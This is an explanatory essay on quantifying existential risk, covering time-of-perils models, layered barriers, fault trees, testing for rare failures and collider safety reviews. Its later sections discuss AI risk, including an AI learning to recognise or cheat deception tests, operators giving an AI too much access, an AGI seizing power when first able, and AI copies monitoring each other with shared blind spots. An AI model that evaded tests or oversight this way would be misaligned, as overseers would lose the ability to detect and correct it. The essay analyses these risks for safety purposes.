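Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century whatever the value of r, because r cancels out. If r is 20%, removing the risk adds 20 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries. If r is 1%, it adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth 100 centuries. A gain of one century is large, but far smaller than the figures Bostrom gets by assuming a very long future. A cut of one percentage point, by contrast, is worth a full century when r is 1% but only five years when r is 20%.

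If later centuries are worth more than this one, removing this century's risk gains more, but the gain is still smaller when the risk per century, r, is high. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much as the first, and so on. The gain is then 100 times the value of the first century when r is 1%, but only five times when r is 20%.

Safety work could be far more valuable if the danger were temporary. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century for a while and then drops permanently to 0.1%, and that every century is worth the same. Removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries if the dangerous period ends with this century, 28 if it lasts ten centuries, and one if it lasts fifty. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper accordingly describes a "time of perils" of less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1% a century.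 Thorstad examined three arguments for expecting such a period and did not find them convincing.

Someone who is unsure about the time of perils can still put a high value on safety. If there is a 10% chance that the danger will end after this century and a 90% chance that it will last forever, removing this century's risk is worth about 21 centuries on average. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a different objection, that advanced technology might create enormous welfare in a short time even if humanity were doomed in the long run.

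A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the hazard could fall as humanity grows, because a catastrophe would have to destroy many independent groups. Eubanks shows that adding copies can protect computer data in the same way. If each copy has a 50% chance of failing each year, starting with one copy and adding another every year gives the data a 29% chance of lasting forever. But even a small constant risk of losing all the copies at once reduces that chance to zero. Distant settlements would help against an asteroid, but not against a danger that could reach all of them.

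Thorstad's result applies to work that makes only this century safer. Permanently cutting the risk from 20% to 10% a century would roughly double the expected length of a society's future. The result is therefore consistent with Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument for an extra nine of reliability, which depends on the improvement lasting. Whether safety work has a lasting effect can matter more than how much risk it removes at first.

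### Growth that first raises the hazard and then lowers it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a time of perils. They begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If one stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, it adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard if society spends a century there, but only 0.05 if society passes through in 50 years. Staying at that stage forever would make an eventual catastrophe certain.

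In this model, faster growth improves the chance of long-term survival if later stages become safe enough; otherwise, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows. The model gives no reason to believe that later stages will be safer, so the economists add a government that can trade consumption for safety.

Write A for the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. The government chooses the share x that they actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety by spending money or banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

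a constant × A^α × x^β.

Here α measures how fast technology raises the hazard, and β how fast a cut in consumption lowers it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much to them that the best policy is to give up nothing, so the hazard rises. As they get richer, consumption matters less and survival matters more, for the reasons in Jones's model. The government then gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". If g is the growth rate of technology, the hazard eventually falls at a yearly rate of

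g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

In their simulation, g is 2%, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year. It is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then starts to fall. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is about 65%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because they chose the numbers partly to produce a hazard of 0.1% today and a peak soon afterwards.

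A sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years. A one-off risk of just over 1% from the new technology would cancel this small gain.

### When faster growth doesn't help

In the model, civilisation can survive only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly, as in the last row of the survival table. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero, because people still want more consumption enough to accept the remaining risk. Catastrophe is then certain at any growth rate, and faster growth can bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that γ is above 1.

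Safety spending also has to be effective enough, which means β must be greater than α. Otherwise, even a society that put all its extra wealth into safety could not reduce the hazard, and only cutting consumption towards zero would save it.

The most doubtful assumption is that governments respond well. The model's planner may care little about the distant future, but it always spends the amount on safety that best serves its goals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work arguing that actual policy falls far short of this. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever the pace of technology. Slow technological growth then leaves some chance of survival, but with faster growth the danger outpaces the safety measures and catastrophe becomes certain. The same could happen if growth sped up the engineering of pathogens but not the development of vaccines.

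The result can also fail if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with them. Suppose a society doubles its pace of development and so runs the same dangerous experiments in half the time. If the yearly hazard doubles, the total hazard stays the same. If the yearly hazard quadruples, perhaps because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, the total doubles. Stopping development altogether would be safest, since the society would never run the remaining experiments.

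A good policy response makes faster development more likely to reduce even this kind of risk, provided that mitigation is already under way. With the simulation's numbers, faster development would lower the total risk unless doubling the pace multiplied the yearly hazard, before any extra safety measures, by 32 or more. But this result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

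Where the result holds, it applies to faster technological progress across the board. A society could instead delay one dangerous technology while speeding up vaccines and other protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because in the model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They support measures to reduce risk that are well targeted and slow general progress only a little.

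## Barriers, redundancy and failures with a common cause

A society that wants to stay within a risk budget of 1 in 10,000 a year needs ways to make dangerous technologies fail less often. Engineers can remove the hazard, leave a margin for error, or add barriers, which are safeguards that must fail before a fault becomes a catastrophe.

Engineers call the removal of a hazard "inherent safety." Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant, whose owners could switch to less dangerous chemicals, build far from towns, or give the workers protective clothing. Switching chemicals is the safest option because a poison cannot leak if it is never in the plant, whereas clothing can tear and towns can spread. A laboratory could likewise study a harmless virus instead of a deadly one, and Jones's suggestion of narrow AI for medical research follows the same principle. However, the property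 that makes a technology dangerous often also makes it useful.

A safety margin protects against weaknesses that nobody has identified. Karim Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, gives the example of a bridge calculated to carry 100 tons. Its operators might allow only 50 tons, or even 10, in case something unforeseen has weakened it.

### Protection against unforeseen dangers

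Jebari, a philosopher, proposes using margins and barriers against extinction risks that nobody has thought of. A probabilistic analysis estimates the chance of each failure on a list, so it omits any failure that nobody listed. Jebari cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who doubts that such an analysis can handle the uncertainty about a system as complex as a nuclear power station. Such systems typically fail because of unforeseen circumstances, gaps in the theory, heavier loads than expected, or human error. With a new technology, engineers also lack the long record of observations needed to measure how robust it is.

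Humanity already has one large safety margin. Jebari points out that few plausible disasters would kill everyone, partly because so many people live in so many places. Diversity is another margin, though people often give it up to save money. Farmers who all keep the most productive breed do better in normal years, but a single new disease could kill a large share of their animals. Jebari thinks human diversity may matter in the same way, and that nobody can predict which kind will prove important.

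He wants each barrier to be strong enough to stop a disaster alone, to keep working if another fails, and to work differently from the others. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls, soldiers with boiling oil, and sometimes a secret way out.

Jebari's main proposal is a last barrier of this sort, a set of isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied. This matters because someone who entered a refuge during a pandemic might already carry the disease. He considers refuges far cheaper than a colony on the Moon. He estimates that a Moon colony of 80 people, about the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth, would cost roughly $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run, and probably more.

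A refuge helps only if the danger cannot get in and eventually passes. It would do little against a permanent global tyranny or an AI that could find and attack it. Saving 80 people matters far more on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view.

Jebari's rules of thumb also don't specify how much protection to add. Anyone choosing between a 50-ton limit and a 10-ton limit still needs some idea of how likely a hidden weakness is, so margins and barriers supplement probability estimates rather than replace them.

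### Prevention, response and resilience

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) group barriers by the stage at which they work. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops it from killing everyone. Engineers call this layering of barriers "defence in depth".

The chance of extinction is the chance that all three layers fail. Suppose that over the next century there is a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic starts, a 20% chance that it then spreads worldwide, and a 5% chance that it then kills everyone. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any of these chances halves the total, so cutting the last from 5% to 2.5% helps as much as cutting the first from 10% to 5%. If the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest, society should work on all three.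 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in each.

The later percentages must apply to pandemics that have already got past the earlier layers. A disease that has spread despite quarantine and vaccines is probably worse than average, so it is also more likely to kill everyone.

Some events weaken several layers without threatening extinction themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these underlying risk factors. A large war, for instance, could make laboratories less secure, draw doctors away from an outbreak, and destroy food stocks. Similarly, in Baum's double catastrophe, a war interrupts the cooling scheme and also weakens the people who must survive the heat.

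*No Place to Hide?*, a study of where people could best withstand disasters such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics, found no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need international trade and cooperation.

Settlements beyond Earth would take a long time to provide any protection. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, supposes a 1% chance of losing everyone on Earth over the next 100 years, and a 90% chance that an independent settlement would survive such an event. A settlement that was ready today would cut the risk to humanity by 0.9 percentage points. One that took 30 years to become independent would cut it by only 0.63 points. A settlement that still relied on Earth for medicines or used the same vulnerable software might fail along with Earth.

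### When barriers fail together

If three barriers are independent and each fails 1 time in 100, all three fail together 1 time in a million. This makes redundancy very attractive, but the calculation is wrong if the barriers can fail for the same reason.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several barriers at once. For example, a flood might disable three pumps in the same basement, or one careless technician might service all three. Suppose each of three barriers has a 1% chance of failing, and 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The chance that this cause disables them all is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million. The system is therefore about 500 times as likely to fail as it would be if all the failures were independent.

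| Number of barriers | No shared causes | 0.5% of failures shared | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

*Chance that every barrier fails, if each fails 1 time in 100. The shared percentages are illustrative.*

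When barriers share 5% of their failures, a third barrier adds little protection and a fourth adds almost none. Making the existing three more different from each other would help much more than adding a fourth. Cutting the shared portion to 0.5% makes the system nearly ten times safer.

If a fault that could destroy civilisation occurs once every ten years, three independent barriers keep the existential hazard at 1 in 10 million a year. If 5% of barrier failures have a common cause, the hazard rises to 1 in 20,000 a year, which uses up half the risk budget.

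A system that needs every one of its parts can be unreliable even when each part is reliable. If it has 100 parts and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5%. Manheim worries in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation is coming to resemble such a system. A traditional farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, and a failure in one of these can affect many farms at once.

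Engineers can build networks that tolerate faults, but Manheim observes that they design for the faults they expect and keep backups to a minimum to save money. He suggests that continued technological development could eventually make a complete collapse almost certain. His argument depends on several assumptions, including that people keep choosing efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as food or transport.

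### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the combinations of failures that produce it. The disaster goes at the top, and its causes branch below. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate means that any one of the events beneath it is enough, so for rare events the probabilities roughly add.

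A laboratory that works on a dangerous virus might have two fans to keep air flowing into the building. Either fan could do the job alone, but a long power cut would stop both. The virus could escape through the air if both fans stopped, or through an infected worker if quarantine failed.

| Combination of failures | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Main fan breaks (1 in 100) AND backup fan breaks (1 in 100) | 1 in 10,000 |
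| Worker catches the virus (1 in 500) AND quarantine fails (1 in 10) | 1 in 5,000 |
| Long power cut | 1 in 2,000 |
| Any of these | About 1 in 1,250 |

*An invented example.*

Engineers call the first three rows minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the disaster. An analyst who forgot about power cuts would have put the total at 1 in 3,300. The tree also helps engineers choose improvements. A third fan would lower the total risk only to about 1 in 1,400, while a generator that halved the danger from power cuts would lower it to 1 in 1,800.

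### A fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response.

The top of the tree is an OR gate, because the launch can happen in calm times or during a crisis. The branch for calm times is an AND gate: a serious false alarm must occur, officials must pass it on to the national leaders, and the leaders must decide to fire. During a crisis, a launch can also happen if nobody explains a minor alarm before the time to decide runs out. The false alarm could come from an ordinary malfunction or from a terrorist nuclear explosion that resembles an attack.

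The researchers took the frequency of alarms from US records for 1977 to 1983, which show 43 to 255 minor alarms a year and either zero or two serious ones. They put the chance of a crisis at up to 6% a year, with 2% most likely, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The median chance of inadvertent war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never act on a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%. Because the ranges are so wide, Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the overall trends than to any particular number.

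On the model's assumptions, crises take up less than 0.2% of the time but account for about half of the average risk. A crisis is a common cause that weakens several barriers at once. In the model, leaders in calm times consider a launch only if both satellites and radar indicate an attack. In a crisis, either is enough, and unexplained minor alarms also become dangerous.

Analysts can also use the model to compare remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both lowered their alert level half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5%. In a post about the study, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cautions that analysts should first check how these measures affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

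The median is close to Hellman's estimate of 1% a year for nuclear war of any kind. This only weakly supports his figure, because the model uses his estimates of how often crises occur and covers just one route to war.

### Fault trees and barriers for AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the same method to AI. They list six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe:

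- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build an AI that is able to start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain. A disaster can look unlikely if it requires many conditions to hold at once. If there were six conditions, each with a 50% chance and independent of the others, the total risk would be 1.6%. But if they always occurred together, it would be 50%. One mistaken belief about how AI systems work could defeat both the containment and the attempt to set safe goals, so the true risk could be well above the figure calculated by assuming independence.

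*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, says existing analyses of AI catastrophe are hard to use directly for decisions such as where to set a risk threshold or which safeguards to fund first.

A more recent example is Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who examine how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They describe six barriers in one possible sequence:

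| Barrier | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI pursues something its designers did not intend |
| Evaluation | Tests miss a dangerous ability |
| Containment | Operators give the AI too much access |
| Governance | A company deploys the AI because it expects its competitors to do so |
| Intervention | People notice the danger too late to stop it |
| Recovery | Too little survives for people to rebuild |

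The sequence doesn't fit every disaster. A criminal who misuses an obedient AI bypasses the alignment barrier. Humans might also lose control by handing AI one decision after another, without any accident that would prompt someone to intervene.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating the barriers as independent, because the same institution, information or mistaken assumption can undermine several of them. Extra approval steps help little if every reviewer relies on the same AI model. Redundancy can also be harmful. A backup can keep hospitals or power grids running while people switch off a dangerous AI, but extra copies of that AI make it harder to switch off.

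The analysis is useful for finding missing barriers, but it does not estimate the probability of catastrophe, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk is 1% or one in a million. According to the analysis, evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence.

### Failures that nobody notices

All these calculations depend on how often a barrier is out of order, which can be hard to know. Joe Rogero, who worked in reliability engineering at ExxonMobil, explains why in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

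A failure is evident if it becomes obvious during normal use, like a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden if it does not, like a flat spare in the boot. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can stick open without anyone noticing. If a furnace then malfunctions and the valve fails to cut off its fuel, the result is a deadly fire instead of an expensive shutdown. Barriers are especially prone to hidden failures because many of them do nothing until there is an emergency.

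Frequent testing shortens the time that a failed barrier goes unnoticed. Suppose that a valve has a 2% chance of sticking each year and stays stuck until somebody tests it. It is out of order about 1% of the time if it is tested every year, and about 9% of the time if it is tested every ten years. If three such valves are tested on unrelated schedules and have no common cause of failure, all three would be stuck at once about 1 time in a million with yearly tests, and about 1 time in 1,200 with tests every ten years.

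Rogero fears that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers sometimes put an AI in a simulated situation where it would benefit from deceiving them. If it does, they have learned something important. But if they then train it to pass such tests, they may teach it to recognise or cheat the tests instead of making it honest. The AI would then still be dangerous, but the tests would no longer reveal it.

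### Why reliable parts are not enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can interact in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that problems spread too quickly for anyone to stop them.

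Perrow doubted that extra barriers or better management would solve the problem. Each new safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. Complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and he thought no organisation could fully provide both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

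Researchers who study high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had very few serious accidents despite complex and tightly coupled operations. Staff trained constantly, reported mistakes and checked each other's work. They followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but let the people with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency.

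Both sides can be right, because a very low accident rate is still not zero. Such a rate is excellent for an airport but may be inadequate for a technology whose first serious accident would leave no chance to recover. High-reliability organisations also learn from practice, as aircraft carrier crews do from thousands of landings, but no organisation can learn from repeated existential catastrophes. Manheim adds that automation is taking people out of many decisions, which removes some of the human flexibility that compensates for fragile machines.

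The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that a system can be unsafe even if all its parts are reliable. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is an example. Its software probably registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. No part had broken, but the designers had failed to allow for how the parts would affect each other. Two more computers with the same software would not have helped, because all three would have made the same error.

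A fault tree that lists only broken parts would leave out such an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, their budgets and the competition they face. They recommend loose coupling, which slows the spread of a failure and gives people time to react. They also advise giving an AI only the powers it needs, and dividing duties so that no single agent controls everything.

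### Does ordinary engineering carry over to AI?

In a 2021 post quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that if AI developers adopt the best practices of other engineering fields, "we'll get there". In 2022, Achiam called for hundreds of pages of specifications setting out how an AI should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable.

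Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built equipment for the Parker Solar Probe that had to work the first time it entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, and it did. They knew exactly what it was supposed to do and under what conditions. They predicted its performance from the properties of its components and compared those predictions with measurements from many tests. A mismatch could reveal a problem nobody had thought of, even if the equipment passed the test. This method partly addresses Jebari's worry about unforeseen dangers, but only for devices that engineers understand well enough to predict how they will perform.

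Byrnes doesn't believe anyone could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. In 1994, nobody could have specified how Amazon should run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could invent new kinds of business without instructions.

Byrnes still thinks developers need the other practices: a deep understanding of the system, tests that check precise predictions, careful construction, and an organisation that investigates faults and near misses. Any specification would probably have to describe the AGI's motives rather than its actions, and Byrnes admits he does not know how to write or test one. He considers these practices the minimum for getting an AGI right the first time, and thinks nobody is close to being able to apply them.

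Developers could try to specify only what an AI must never do. A commenter on Byrnes's post recommends Leveson's methods, in which engineers identify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Byrnes replies that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If it could reliably follow the spirit of the list, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to build such an AI. This is a strong objection to relying on the AI's obedience. It is weaker against external barriers, such as limits on access to money, laboratories or computer networks, because those can work even if the AI's motives are bad.

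Another commenter points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their current models. Byrnes accepts that developers can make an AI very reliable at a particular task in familiar conditions, but he doubts that it would stay reliable when conditions change. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm indoor track might work 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. Developers can test an AGI safely only while it has no real opportunity to seize power, so its first real opportunity will come in conditions they haven't tested.

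Another suggestion is to have many copies of an AI supervise each other, so that the rest can catch the few that misbehave. Institutions made up of imperfect people work similarly. But copies of the same model are likely to share many faults. If three copies each miss 1 dangerous action in 100, and half of those misses have a cause common to all three, then all three will miss about 1 dangerous action in 200. Different models, human reviewers and simple mechanical limits would make better barriers, provided they do not share blind spots.

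## What evidence can show about a failure that has never happened

Calculations about barriers are only as good as the failure rates that go into them. When failures are fairly common, engineers can measure those rates by testing, but testing works badly when failures are very rare.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose that a device has passed n independent trials, and that its chance of failing in each one is p. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A higher p would make the clean run even less likely, so statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about

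3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. The trials must also resemble real use, unlike laps of Byrnes's warm indoor track.

Two papers from 1993 applied this to software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered failure rates as low as one per billion hours, the level expected of the most critical systems on airliners. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand.

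Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Engineers can fix each error they find, record how the time between failures lengthens, and extrapolate the trend, but reaching such low rates still takes far too much testing. Separate teams can also write several versions of a program, so that one version's error does not matter if the others are right. This helps a great deal if the versions fail independently, but confirming their independence at these rates would take as much testing as before. In experiments, programmers working separately had often made mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

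In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if we know nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours without failure after a thousand hours of testing must have been confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the structure of the system, helped, but not enough to support claims of one failure in a billion hours.

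The 3/n rule also applies to history, if we treat each year as a trial. Eighty years without a nuclear war rule out only yearly rates above about 4%. Two million years of survival by the genus *Homo* would limit the yearly risk of natural extinction to about 1 in 670,000, close to the 1 in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. This estimate raises a problem that does not arise with aircraft software.

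### Why survivors find a clean record

Unlike a test failure that destroys a computer, a failure that destroys everyone leaves nobody to count it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this observation-selection effect with a simple model of a huge volcanic eruption.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of such an eruption, which kills everyone 90% of the time. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. People also remain on the 500 planets that had no eruption, for a total of 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of these, or 9%, have any trace of an eruption, so anyone who estimated the risk by surveying them would get 9% instead of 50%. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivors would find a trace of one, whether the risk had been 50% or 1%.

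Even if an eruption is always fatal, being alive may still be some evidence that the risk is low. Out of 1,000 planets, a 1% risk leaves people on 990 and a 50% risk leaves them on only 500. The evidence depends on the assumption that we should reason as if chance had picked us from all the observers who might have existed. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, call this assumption controversial and disagree about it among themselves.

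The safest evidence concerns disasters that people would have survived to observe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years. If Mars had collapsed and Earth had survived, we could detect the remnant by its gravity. Very old stars provide similar evidence. Scientists can also measure the rates of asteroid impacts and stellar explosions without relying on Earth's survival as evidence.

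None of this evidence helps with dangers that require technology. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not generally apply to man-made disasters such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms. Partial failures are more informative than survival about those dangers. The nuclear crises Hellman describes and the accident records of pathogen laboratories are useful because people survived to record what happened.

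### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had no record of any kind to rely on. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, but physicists at Los Alamos kept studying the question during the war.

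Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated 1946, the year after the test. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, so they compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at temperatures no bomb then under consideration could produce.

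This argument relies on known physics, not on a count of past successes. But the ratio of 1.6 is only a margin, and the report gives no figure for the probability of disaster. According to the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

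The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project. By her account, Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

The origin of that figure is unclear. Kent found no basis for it in the 1946 report. He inferred that Compton probably did say it, because he knew of no attempt by Compton to correct the article. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large, because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly occur.

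Compton's figure is therefore poor evidence of the risk, but it may show how much risk he would have accepted. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million meant an expected loss of around 7,000 lives, without counting future generations.

### Cosmic rays as natural experiments

Colliders raised a similar worry in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. After letters in *Scientific American* and alarming newspaper stories, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

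In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters. The first was a black hole that would swallow the Earth, which they dismissed because gravity would be far too weak in RHIC's collisions. The second was vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision might tip it into a different one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

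The third possibility, which Jaffe and colleagues discussed at greatest length, was that the collider would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract an ordinary nucleus, absorb it and grow, and might eventually convert the whole planet into strange matter. They gave several theoretical reasons to think this impossible in practice. Strangelets are cold and fragile, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. A deliberately generous estimate of the chance that the collider would make one typical dangerous strangelet in its lifetime was about 2 in 10^35.

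They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, compared with 2 × 10^11 collisions planned at RHIC over ten years. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

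But a cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a nucleus that is almost still, so any strangelet it creates would fly on at great speed and probably break up in the next collision. At the RHIC collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star formed from it. They would then convert the star into strange matter, and it would explode much like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often such collisions can produce dangerous strangelets.

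| Natural collisions used as evidence | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, at the energy of older accelerators | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, on the Moon, at the energy of older accelerators | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | – |
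| Heavy nuclei meeting head-on in space, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

*Limits on the strangelet risk from Jaffe and colleagues (the Moon) and Dar and colleagues (space). Expected deaths assume six billion people.*

The more closely natural collisions must resemble those at RHIC, the fewer qualify and the weaker the limit becomes. The limit from space also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second could do its damage at RHIC, while one made in space might decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered the assumptions needed to defeat these limits highly contrived. But they acknowledged that observation alone could not provide an entirely satisfactory limit, and relied mainly on their theoretical arguments.

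### How the limits were presented

Kent objected to physicists who described the observational limits as reassuring by themselves. He set aside the theoretical arguments. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and he accepted that the true risk might be exactly zero.

Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their upper limit on the risk of catastrophe is about 2 in a billion per year. At that limit, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The observations show only that destruction is unlikely to come early in that period.

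The Brookhaven panel made a similar mistake. In the first version of its report, some of the limits were ten times weaker than those in the table, and one allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. The panel wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the panel removed such remarks and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original version. He knew of no effort to seek approval again or to tell the public about the change.

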